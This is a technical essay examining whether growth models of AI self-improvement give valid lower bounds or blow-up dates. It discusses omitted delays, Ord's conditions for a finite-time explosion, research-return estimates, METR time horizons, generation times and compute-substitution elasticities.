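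A model's lower bound can be false if the model omits delays. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years. If the omitted delays stretch the doubling time to three years, the quantity grows only about tenfold. For 32-fold growth to remain a lower bound, the omitted gains must raise the growth rate by a factor of at least 1.5 to cancel the delays.

| Speed-up from omitted gains | Slow-down from omitted delays | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
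|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 years | 32 times |
| 1.5 times | None | 1.3 years | 181 times |
| None | 1.5 times | 3 years | 10 times |
| 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 years | 18 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 years | 32 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 years | 102 times |

The model omits real gains of 1.25 times, but the bound still fails, so leaving something out of a model is not enough to make its result a lower bound.

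Bounds from explosive models are more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than bounds from exponential ones. In the p = 2 example, the model reaches 34 after 2.8 years, but a quantity that grows 1.5 times more slowly at every level reaches only 2.8. The same slowdown reduces the exponential model's value from 2.6 to 1.9. The dates change much less, with the blow-up moving from 2.9 years to 4.3. A moderate error in the model can therefore make the predicted level on a particular day wrong by a factor of ten, yet leave a claim that something will happen within five years correct.

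The effect of an omitted gain also depends on whether it happens once or recurs. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If he spends the interest, he has $100,500 a year from then on. His income keeps growing only if he reinvests. A one-time gain in efficiency works like the single bond. Suppose a quantity doubles every three years, but a model projects that it will double every two. A tenfold gain at the start would put the quantity above the projection, but the projection would catch up after about 20 years.

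### Gains and obstacles outside the models

The table lists the main factors the models leave out. The speed model is Yudkowsky's economy of uploads with an exponential R. The efficiency model is the simplest form of the recent equation for software, with a constant supply of computing.

| Factor | Effect on growth | Speed model | Efficiency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter systems | Raises | Omitted | Omitted |
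| Better algorithms | Raises | Omitted | Included |
| More researchers | Raises | Omitted | Included |
| More money and hardware | Raises | Included | Omitted |
| Ideas that get harder to find | Lowers | Omitted | Included |
| Delays in training, experiments and construction | Lowers | Omitted | Omitted |
| Shortages of energy, materials or data | Lowers | Omitted | Omitted |
| Physical limits | Lowers | Omitted | Omitted |
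| Decisions to slow down or stop | Lowers | Omitted | Omitted |

Counting the rows doesn't show whether a model gives a lower bound, because one large gain could outweigh several small obstacles. The balance can also change as the quantity grows. Shortages and physical limits may hardly matter for the first tenfold increase, then become the most important factors. A model might therefore give a valid lower bound for the first few years of an explosion and an overestimate afterwards.

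A more complete model also leaves fewer reasons to think its results are too low. The efficiency model already includes better algorithms and more machine researchers, so neither is a reason to think it too cautious. The remaining reasons are more hardware and the effect of greater intelligence, which nobody has measured.

The argument from options in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is reasonable when applied to opportunities. Researchers who can do everything the model allows, and more, should be able to match or exceed its results. But the argument doesn't cover delays, because having more options doesn't remove them.

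The argument applies to whatever the researchers are trying to increase, which may not be the quantity in the equation. Suppose they move half their effort from efficiency to intelligence. If no effort was duplicated before (λ = 1), efficiency at first grows half as fast as in the model and falls below the supposed bound. The systems may still become more capable overall, and efficiency may later catch up as the researchers get smarter. But the option to work on intelligence supports a lower bound on overall research ability, not on efficiency.

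### Obstacles that faster minds can shorten

Faster researchers can get past some obstacles sooner, which is a good reason to expect the omitted obstacles to matter less than they do today. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered a case in which chips stop improving until researchers achieve a difficult breakthrough that would take ten years at human speed. Uploads already running 64 times as fast as people would finish the work in 57 days.

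A 57-day gap is long by the model's standards. Yudkowsky took 18 months as the doubling time at human speed, so without the gap, a curve that had reached 64 would reach infinity in 12 more days. The ratio of the gap to this remaining time is the same at every speed, because faster researchers shorten both equally. If such a gap occurs, the uninterrupted curve is therefore not a lower bound, unless some other omitted gain makes up for the delay. Growth could still be extremely fast, which is the looser claim that many supporters care about.

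Other obstacles take a fixed amount of calendar time. If a factory takes two years to build, researchers who think 64 times as fast experience the wait as 128 years. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by giving the uploads equally fast robots. He added that if senses and hands were the limiting resource, R should describe improvement in them rather than in chips.

Real chip development faces both kinds of obstacle. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years in the future would change Intel's pace very little, perhaps shortening an 18-month doubling by a month. Jed, a commenter who had worked at Intel, thought computing power mattered much more and expected such computers to make the chip design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving it requires physical experiments, many of which would not speed up, so a model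 based only on the designers' speed would overestimate progress.

Limits other than hardware could also stop an AI system from improving. In his 1998 analysis, Yudkowsky described a loop between intelligence and efficiency. A more intelligent system can improve its own code, and more efficient code gives it more intelligence from the same hardware. Progress stops at what he called a bottleneck, where a gain in intelligence brings almost no gain in efficiency.

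Yudkowsky was answering the philosopher Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would quickly become far superhuman. Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right. Since all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, that level might be a natural stopping point for minds. But he disagreed because human intelligence did not design the brain's wiring, so the human level is weak evidence of where a system that can redesign itself would stop. He expected AI to get stuck below the human level and then pass it in a sudden jump.

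But he also allowed that, with an unlucky combination of hardware and efficiency, AI could remain at the human level for years, and he guessed an upper limit of ten. His doublings go to infinity in four. The two estimates are compatible if "pessimistic" means that the four-year figure is probably too slow, but not if it means that progress must be at least that fast.

### Why an infinite curve cannot be a floor

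Yudkowsky reported opinions that the process might go on forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence. If it dies out, a model that reaches infinity on a particular date cannot remain a lower bound.

If a real quantity can never exceed M times its starting level, it falls below the model's curve once the curve passes that limit. Smarter systems might raise M, but the curve would still pass any finite limit. *Sustained Strong Recursion* says that an infinite amount of computation in a finite time would require a different kind of physical law from those known today.

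The exponent p determines how long before the blow-up the bound must fail. If M is a million, the model's curve in the p = 2 example passes M only 91 seconds before the blow-up, so the failure may not matter in practice. With p = 1.1 and the same initial growth rate, the blow-up comes after 29 years, and the curve passes M more than seven years before that. Growth usually slows before it reaches a limit, so the real quantity is likely to fall below the curve before the curve reaches M.

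A useful lower bound needs to include a level that computation will at least reach, as well as a starting level. A supporter might claim that computation will grow at least a hundredfold within five years of the automation of AI research. Critics could then look for obstacles that would take effect before computation reached that level, and wouldn't need to consider the ultimate limits of physics.

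### Bounds that people can break by choice

People can also deliberately slow the growth, even when there are no technical obstacles to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists possible restrictions on AI that improves AI, such as a limit on monthly capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels and bans on some methods.

AI companies have already paused some of their own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

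These pauses did not stop all AI research, and their effect on overall progress may have been small. A complete two-week stop would leave an exponential with a two-year doubling time only 1.3 percent below its original curve. With p = 2, the effect could be much larger. A quantity that stopped for two weeks and otherwise followed the equation exactly would be at 75 on the day the model reaches infinity.

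A supporter can reply that the bound applies only if nobody chooses to slow down. The AI Futures Project puts a similar condition on its forecasts. The result is then a lower bound on what developers could achieve rather than on what they will achieve, which is useful to someone deciding whether to restrict them. The condition may be least likely to hold when progress is fastest, because governments and companies then have the most reason to intervene.

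### Computation, speed and achievement

A lower bound on total computation does not imply a lower bound on speed. Yudkowsky pointed out that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Both groups supply ten thousand years of work, but some tasks can't start until others are finished. In the comments on his 2008 post, he noted that Intel's chips had stopped getting faster at running a single sequence of operations, and that the company was turning to chips with several processors. Total computation could then keep growing even though each step took as long as before.

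In his own model, he avoided the difficulty by assuming that a brain does many things in parallel, so extra processors could still make an upload think faster. That is plausible for uploads, but parallel processing would not help with an experiment whose next step depends on the last result.

Predicting what computation will achieve requires a further assumption, because people may use additional computation badly. Eugene Leitl replied to Yudkowsky on the mailing list in 1996, two days after the doublings appeared. He thought that hardware growth was already levelling off, and complained that faster machines had become less useful. His old home computer had started in about a second, ready to program, while his newer one needed many layers of software before he could begin work. He saw little or no gain in speed for the user.

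Another message on the list made a similar objection, that someone who thinks faster but keeps the same basic concepts will just "miss the point a hundred times faster". Yudkowsky answered in January 1997 that an uploaded mind would have the equivalent of several million years to improve its concepts, far longer than any human philosopher has had. He said such a mind might miss the point the first ten times and still understand it eventually.

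This is a good answer if the mind can change how it thinks. But a model in which only speed increases leaves that change out, so the answer depends on the same omitted gain that was supposed to make the model conservative. The chimpanzee example also counts against any guarantee from speed alone, since Yudkowsky used it to show that extra time does not make up for a less capable mind. A modeller would need to know the fewest discoveries that a given amount of computation can produce to turn a lower bound on computation into one on discoveries. That number could be zero for a problem beyond the abilities of the minds doing the work.

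## Whether data can settle the shape of the growth

A forecaster needs a value for the growth exponent, p, to give a blow-up date. A lower bound requires only evidence that p is at least 1, because the percentage growth rate then never falls below its starting value. In that case, a quantity that now doubles every two years will reach a hundred times its present level within 13.3 years, whether p is 1.01 or 2. But measurements so far have put p on both sides of 1.

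### How much depends on the exponent

The table shows a quantity whose growth rate at the start would double it every two years.

| Growth exponent p | Growth in the first year | Time to grow a hundredfold | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 | 46% | 5.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.1 | 42.3% | 10.6 years | 29 years |
| 1.01 | 41.5% | 13.0 years | 289 years |
| 1 | 41.4% | 13.3 years | Never |
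| 0.9 | 40.6% | 16.9 years | Never |

Lowering p from 1.1 to 0.9 changes growth in the first year by less than two percentage points and delays the hundredfold rise by about six years, but it also removes the blow-up that would otherwise occur at 29 years. A measurement of p as 1 ± 0.1 therefore supports a rough forecast of when the quantity will have grown a hundredfold, but no forecast of a blow-up.

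The exponent p shows more directly in how quickly the doubling time shrinks. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 2 each takes half as long, which would be obvious after two or three doublings. At p = 1.1 each is only 6.7 percent shorter, so the doubling time halves only after ten doublings, when the quantity has grown a thousandfold. At p = 1.01, halving the doubling time takes a hundred doublings.

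### Curves that separate late

The solution that Moravec published in 2003 shows how little early data reveal. For p = 1.1 it is

x = (10/(10 − t))^10

If a quantity starts by doubling every two years, one unit of time here is 2.9 years. At first x is barely above an exponential with the same starting growth rate. After five units, or about 14 years, x is 1,024 and the exponential is 148.

An observer has to estimate the starting growth rate from the same data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. Suppose the observer draws an exponential through two points on Moravec's curve, one at the start and one after one unit. Halfway between those points, the exponential is only 1.4 percent too high. After five units, the exponential gives 194, while Moravec's curve gives 1,024.

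It is harder still to distinguish a curve that blows up from one that accelerates without blowing up. Moravec's logarithmic equation has a gentler version,

dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)/10)

Its solution is a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. At the start, its growth rate equals that of the curve with p = 1.1 and rises equally fast.

| Time | Exponential | Double exponential (never infinite) | Exponent 1.1 (infinite at t = 10) |
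|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.15 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 148 | 657 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 22,000 | 29 million | Infinite |

The two accelerating curves differ by 0.2 percent after one unit of time and by a factor of less than 1.6 after five. The gap becomes enormous only near the blow-up.

A rising growth rate is evidence against a simple exponential, but it does little to show which accelerating curve is right. This weakens Kurzweil's suggestion that past data might be enough to justify double exponential growth.

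### Ord's condition for a blow-up

Even perfect data would leave the question open. Suppose an observer knew exactly how fast a quantity had grown at every level it had reached so far. Let f(A) be the speed of growth at level A. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the quantity has a blow-up date if f(A) is positive at every higher level and the integral

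∫ dA/f(A)

from the present level to infinity is finite. The integral is the total time that all the remaining gains will take. It covers levels that the quantity has not yet reached, about which the observer has no measurements.

Two examples show how misleading the measured range can be. In both, the quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every two years.

- The exponent is 2 until the quantity reaches 100, and 1 from then on. The quantity grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years and then doubles every week, but it never becomes infinite.
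- The exponent is 0.5 until the quantity reaches 100, and 2 from then on. The quantity takes 52 years to grow a hundredfold, and its percentage growth rate falls the whole time. It becomes infinite 29 years later.

Anyone who measured these quantities below 100 and extended the result would get the wrong answer both times.

In Ord's example, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, so it stays finite at every date.

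Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts an exponent above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and an exponent below 1 as evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing and how far the generation time can fall.

AI research could plausibly produce a misleading exponent through what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if that process eventually needs no computing, the total only halves. Measurements during the spurt would suggest an exponent above 1 that could not last.

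Ord's result undermines a blow-up date much more than a forecast over a limited range. In the first example, the exponent of 2 gave the correct hundredfold rise and was wrong only for what came afterwards. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues say that even a local acceleration would be notable, though their test for acceleration also applies only at the current level.

### Measured returns to research

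Nobody can measure p directly until AI does the research, so the available estimates are of the research returns, r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort. They note that this method is exact only while growth is steady, which it would not be during an intelligence explosion.

They cite a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho for the finding that software progress does not accelerate by itself when people do the research.

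Eth and Davidson collected the research group Epoch AI's estimates of r for several kinds of software. The table converts each estimate into a growth exponent, assuming that AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing and that λ, which measures how well extra researchers work in parallel, is 0.6. The last column gives the blow-up date as a multiple of the initial doubling time.

| Software | Research returns r | Exponent p | Blow-up date |
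|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.85 | Never |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 | 1.05 | 26 doubling times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.17 | 8.4 doubling times |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | 1.23 | 6.4 doubling times |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.43 | 3.4 doubling times |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its 5th to 95th percentile range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. Growth does not blow up at the low end of that range, but at the high end it does so after about four doubling times. The true uncertainty is wider because the number of researchers is an imperfect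 measure of effort. The average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew.

They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by around 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they advised readers to treat with particular skepticism.

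From these figures, Eth and Davidson estimated that r is about 1 to 4 for AI software. They adjusted the measured values upwards because training efficiency omits two sources of progress. Techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and software also gives AI systems new abilities, which might double it again. They then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 because computing grew throughout the period of the data, and faster computers may have made the software discoveries possible. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the measured values, and nobody has measured them directly.

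Cunningham and colleagues later calculated an r of almost exactly 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort, including computing for experiments, both triple every year. Small changes to these inputs move the result across the threshold. If effort only doubled each year, r would be 1.6. Epoch estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. If research effort triples each year, that range alone puts r between 0.5 and 1.5.

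Even an exact value of r would not determine p. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Halving both parameters, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, leaves r unchanged but lowers p to 1.05, so the blow-up takes twice as long from the same starting growth rate. A record of steady growth fits both cases equally well because it reveals only the ratio of λ to β.

A sudden change in research effort would distinguish λ = 0.6 from λ = 0.3. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, progress would immediately become 52 percent faster at the higher value but only 23 percent faster at the lower one.

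### How strong the feedback is now

Returns to research matter for an intelligence explosion only if better AI increases research effort. People still do much of the research today, so doubling software efficiency does not double research effort the way it would in models that assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this feedback is already strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as people and computing.

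They measured AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, doubling the effective compute used to train a model added about 4.5 points. If r equals 1, progress accelerates when a doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort, so for progress to accelerate, each point must add at least 15 percent to research effort.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI contributed roughly nothing in early 2025, and for the present they used the fourfold gain from Anthropic's April 2026 survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. To meet the threshold, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

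Like Kokotajlo, the authors think the fourfold figure is too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineering is also only one part of research, so a given gain for engineers raises total research effort by a smaller amount.

But the threshold is uncertain. The paper lists estimates of software progress ranging from a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year. The table shows how these estimates change the result if research effort triples each year.

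| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Research returns r | Research effort needed from each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

These estimates measure different things. The lowest is for small models, and the highest covers every kind of software improvement, not just initial training. Under the highest estimate, Anthropic's 9 percent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but METR's 2 to 4 percent would not.

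The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, so the recent gain may be larger. A fourfold gain is two doublings. If the second doubling came entirely within the last 4.5 points, each of those points added 15 percent, and the feedback would already be at the threshold. The paper gives some evidence of a rise. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

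However, OpenAI's figure could also mean that companies are putting far more AI labour into research, in which case research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. The same rate of software progress would then imply a lower r and a higher threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration now but could become strong enough later. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Most combinations of their inputs put the feedback below the threshold, but the margin is smaller than the disagreement about how fast software is improving. The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, which could make progress accelerate even with weaker feedback through software.

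### What time horizons show

METR's time horizons seem better suited to showing the shape of the growth because they form a single series going back to 2019. But the trend depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series. At those rates, a thousandfold increase would take 2.4, 3.6 or 5.4 years.

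If growth had always been exponential, the estimated doubling time would hardly depend on the starting year. The shorter recent doubling times therefore suggest that progress has sped up, but they don't show whether it is still speeding up. Growth might accelerate smoothly, as in an equation with p above 1, or it might have switched once, around 2024, from a slower exponential to a faster one. The two cases lead to very different forecasts.

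*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, treats METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together. It fits four growth curves, all of which match the data about equally well. The table gives the average forecast dates for when AI will complete half of the tasks that take a person one month, and half of those that take 125 years.

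| Shape of the curve | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (turned out faster than exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates that the growing curves give for one-month tasks differ by less than a year, and those for 125-year tasks differ by two and a half years. None of these curves has a blow-up date. The analyst also tried a curve that does have one, but found that the data had no effect on the estimated date, which matched the analyst's initial assumption.

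The level of the time horizons is also uncertain, but this matters less, because an error in the shape of the growth can shift a forecast by far more. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) considered it possible that its horizons for 80 percent success should be up to 50 percent higher. The reanalysis gave values about ten times lower. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which delays a forecast by 14 months at the estimated doubling time of 4.3 months.

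The dates forecast by the AI Futures Project's model depend heavily on its acceleration parameter, which METR changed to move the date for the Automated Coder by two decades. At the default value of 0.92, each doubling of the time horizon requires 8 percent less progress than the last, which would correspond to p = 1.12 if progress came at a steady pace. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing the value to 1, for exponential growth, moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of inputs, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034. In a note on the limitations of the time horizon measure, METR (2026) says there is little data for setting this parameter.

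### Data that would narrow the question

AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Estimates of software progress have been weak since 2024 because companies rarely publish how much computing they use to train new models. Those figures would help show whether efficiency is growing 3-fold or 10-fold a year, and so which row of the threshold table applies.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. The share spent on running AI systems would provide a separate test of the feedback. Older estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch index is equivalent to about 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to total research effort. To reach the 15 percent threshold, AI labour would have to account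 for at least half of research spending under the higher estimate, and all of it under the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share, though they think it is probably still low. This calculation assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, and it uses per-point estimates from much earlier models.

To estimate λ, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers or computing and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Answers near 20 percent for twice the staff would suggest a λ of about 0.3, and answers near 50 percent would suggest 0.6. Managers may guess badly, but even rough answers would help because λ can't be estimated from steady past growth.

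To find β, researchers need to know how the work required for an improvement changes as software gets better. One source is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the full speedup took around 5,600 hours. This rate is an average, so researchers would need separate estimates for early and late improvements to tell whether the later gains were harder to find.

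METR also gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and budgets of up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions. Such tests need repeating with each new generation of AI, since a single result can mislead in either direction. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. The robot's first results would look impressive, but the gains would soon shrink unless the next robot could reach higher.

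The hardest thing to learn from past data is whether software would keep improving without more computing, because software efficiency and computing have grown together. An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues shows the problem with an extreme example. Let T be the computing used for training and A the efficiency of the software. In the usual model, capability is A × T. In the alternative, software improvements help only until A equals T, after which only more computing helps. If T has always been larger than A, the two models fit every past observation equally well. If computing then stops growing, capability can rise without limit in the first model but stops at T² in the second. A company could tell the models apart by holding its computing constant while its researchers kept improving the software, but only if A caught up with T during the test.

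## Delays, bottlenecks and physical limits

In the growth equations, every gain speeds up research the moment it appears. Real improvement comes in steps, because someone has to design, train or build a new system before it can help with the next one. Research uses computing as well as researchers, and physics limits what any machine can compute. These obstacles surely rule out an infinity, but forecasts and lower bounds depend more on whether they take effect while growth is still modest.

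### Improvement in steps

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord defines the generation time as the time taken by one trip round the improvement loop. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

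Let Aₙ be the level after n generations, and let each generation add an amount that depends on the current level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every generation takes the same time, no choice of f produces a blow-up, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Even f(A) = A² gives only double exponential growth. A blow-up is also impossible if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

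A blow-up therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that A has a blow-up date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without limit.

A passes every finite level by some finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains do not. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds a fixed limit, however many generations finish.

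Yudkowsky's doublings meet both conditions, since their times add up to four years while the gains have no limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on would not be enough, because their sum grows without limit, though ever more slowly.

If generation times shrink too slowly, A never becomes infinite in finite time, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it exceeds 10⁶⁰⁰ after four generations, or about two units of time, but it never blows up. In another example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 101 units, although it has gained only about 225 by time 90. The theorem shows whether a blow-up is possible, but in these examples the process without one grows far faster before the other blows up.

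The doubling time of A can shrink even if generations stay the same length. Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply A by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but A stays finite at every date.

### A shortest possible generation

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that computation doubles with each generation, and that the first five generations take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If generation times kept halving, computation would become infinite after four years. If every later generation took one month instead, computation would double every month but remain finite at any given time.

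After four years, computation has grown by a factor of 64. After five, it has grown by a factor of about 260,000, while a quantity that doubled smoothly every two years would have grown by a factor of less than 6. The table shows the results for longer minimums.

| Shortest generation | Growth after 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | 1.1 billion times |
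| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 8,192 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |

All four minimums remove the infinity, but a one-month minimum still allows an explosion by any ordinary standard. With a twelve-month minimum, growth is only about three times the steady trend after five years.

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have four phases:

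1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly today's pace.
2. AI does more of the research, generation times fall, and the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster, machine-driven rate.
4. The quantity approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The growth equations with p above 1 could fit the second phase well but fail in the third. The third phase is exponential only if each generation multiplies the quantity by a constant factor. If each generation added a constant amount instead, growth would become nearly linear.

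In the example with a one-month minimum, the second phase ends after 46.5 months. With a ceiling a million times above the starting level, the third phase lasts about 15 months, ignoring any gradual slowdown. Raising the ceiling to a trillion times the starting level adds only 20 months. Ord also notes that progress could be dangerously fast without the curve changing shape. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

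### How long generations take

There is little published evidence on current generation times. Ord gives only rough lengths for a few loops. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model, takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the software that organizes a model's work and gives it tools, can take seconds. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

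Even if each rewrite took only seconds, a fixed model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes, because the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An explosion also has to go through slower loops.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks these loops without giving durations. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, where the main delay is training new models. It expects chip production to come last, with the longest delays, because companies have to build new factories. This order counts against forecasts of a sudden explosion, because Forethought also considers chip production the most likely of the three loops to sustain acceleration on its own, and software the least likely.

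When software efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Suppose the first training run takes three months, and developers use part of each doubling to shorten the next run by a factor of 1.41. The runs then take 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months and so on. Infinitely many runs would take about ten months in total, even though developers use much of each gain to train better models. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up their own training in this way, but did not suggest that the improvements could continue forever.

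Some part of each generation will be hard to speed up. If every new model requires two weeks of tests, software can still go through 26 generations a year, whereas a two-year wait for each new factory would limit chip production to one generation every two years. A fixed delay of weeks has little effect on a forecast of the first year, which helps explain why Davidson and Houlden found that adding training time barely changed their results.

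### Whether research stalls without more computing

Short generations don't help if researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas. Sceptics of a software-only explosion argue that AI research is largely experimental, so millions of artificial researchers sharing a fixed supply of computing power would mostly wait for results. These researchers could make experiments more efficient, but each further advance would require more experiments.

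Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1 percent relative to computing, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ percent more computing per worker. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing when σ is above 1, but the shortage eventually limits progress when σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced labour in the research equation with

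F = [γC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is labour, C is the computing available for research, and γ is the weight on computing. If σ is below 1, F can't exceed a fixed ceiling however large L becomes. The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows but computing doesn't, with equal weights and no duplicated effort.

| Elasticity σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
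|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times faster | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 66 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 316 times | No limit |

Once research effort reaches its ceiling, it behaves like a fixed number of human researchers. The growth exponent is then 1−β, which is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. So if σ is below 1, a blow-up requires ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, a blow-up requires λ to exceed β. Davidson and Houlden's equation is the case where σ equals 1, so it has no hard ceiling on research speed.

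These conditions describe the long run. If σ = 0.91 and ideas get harder to find, a blow-up is impossible, but research can still become hundreds of times faster before the shortage stops further acceleration.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of this shift gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for computing.

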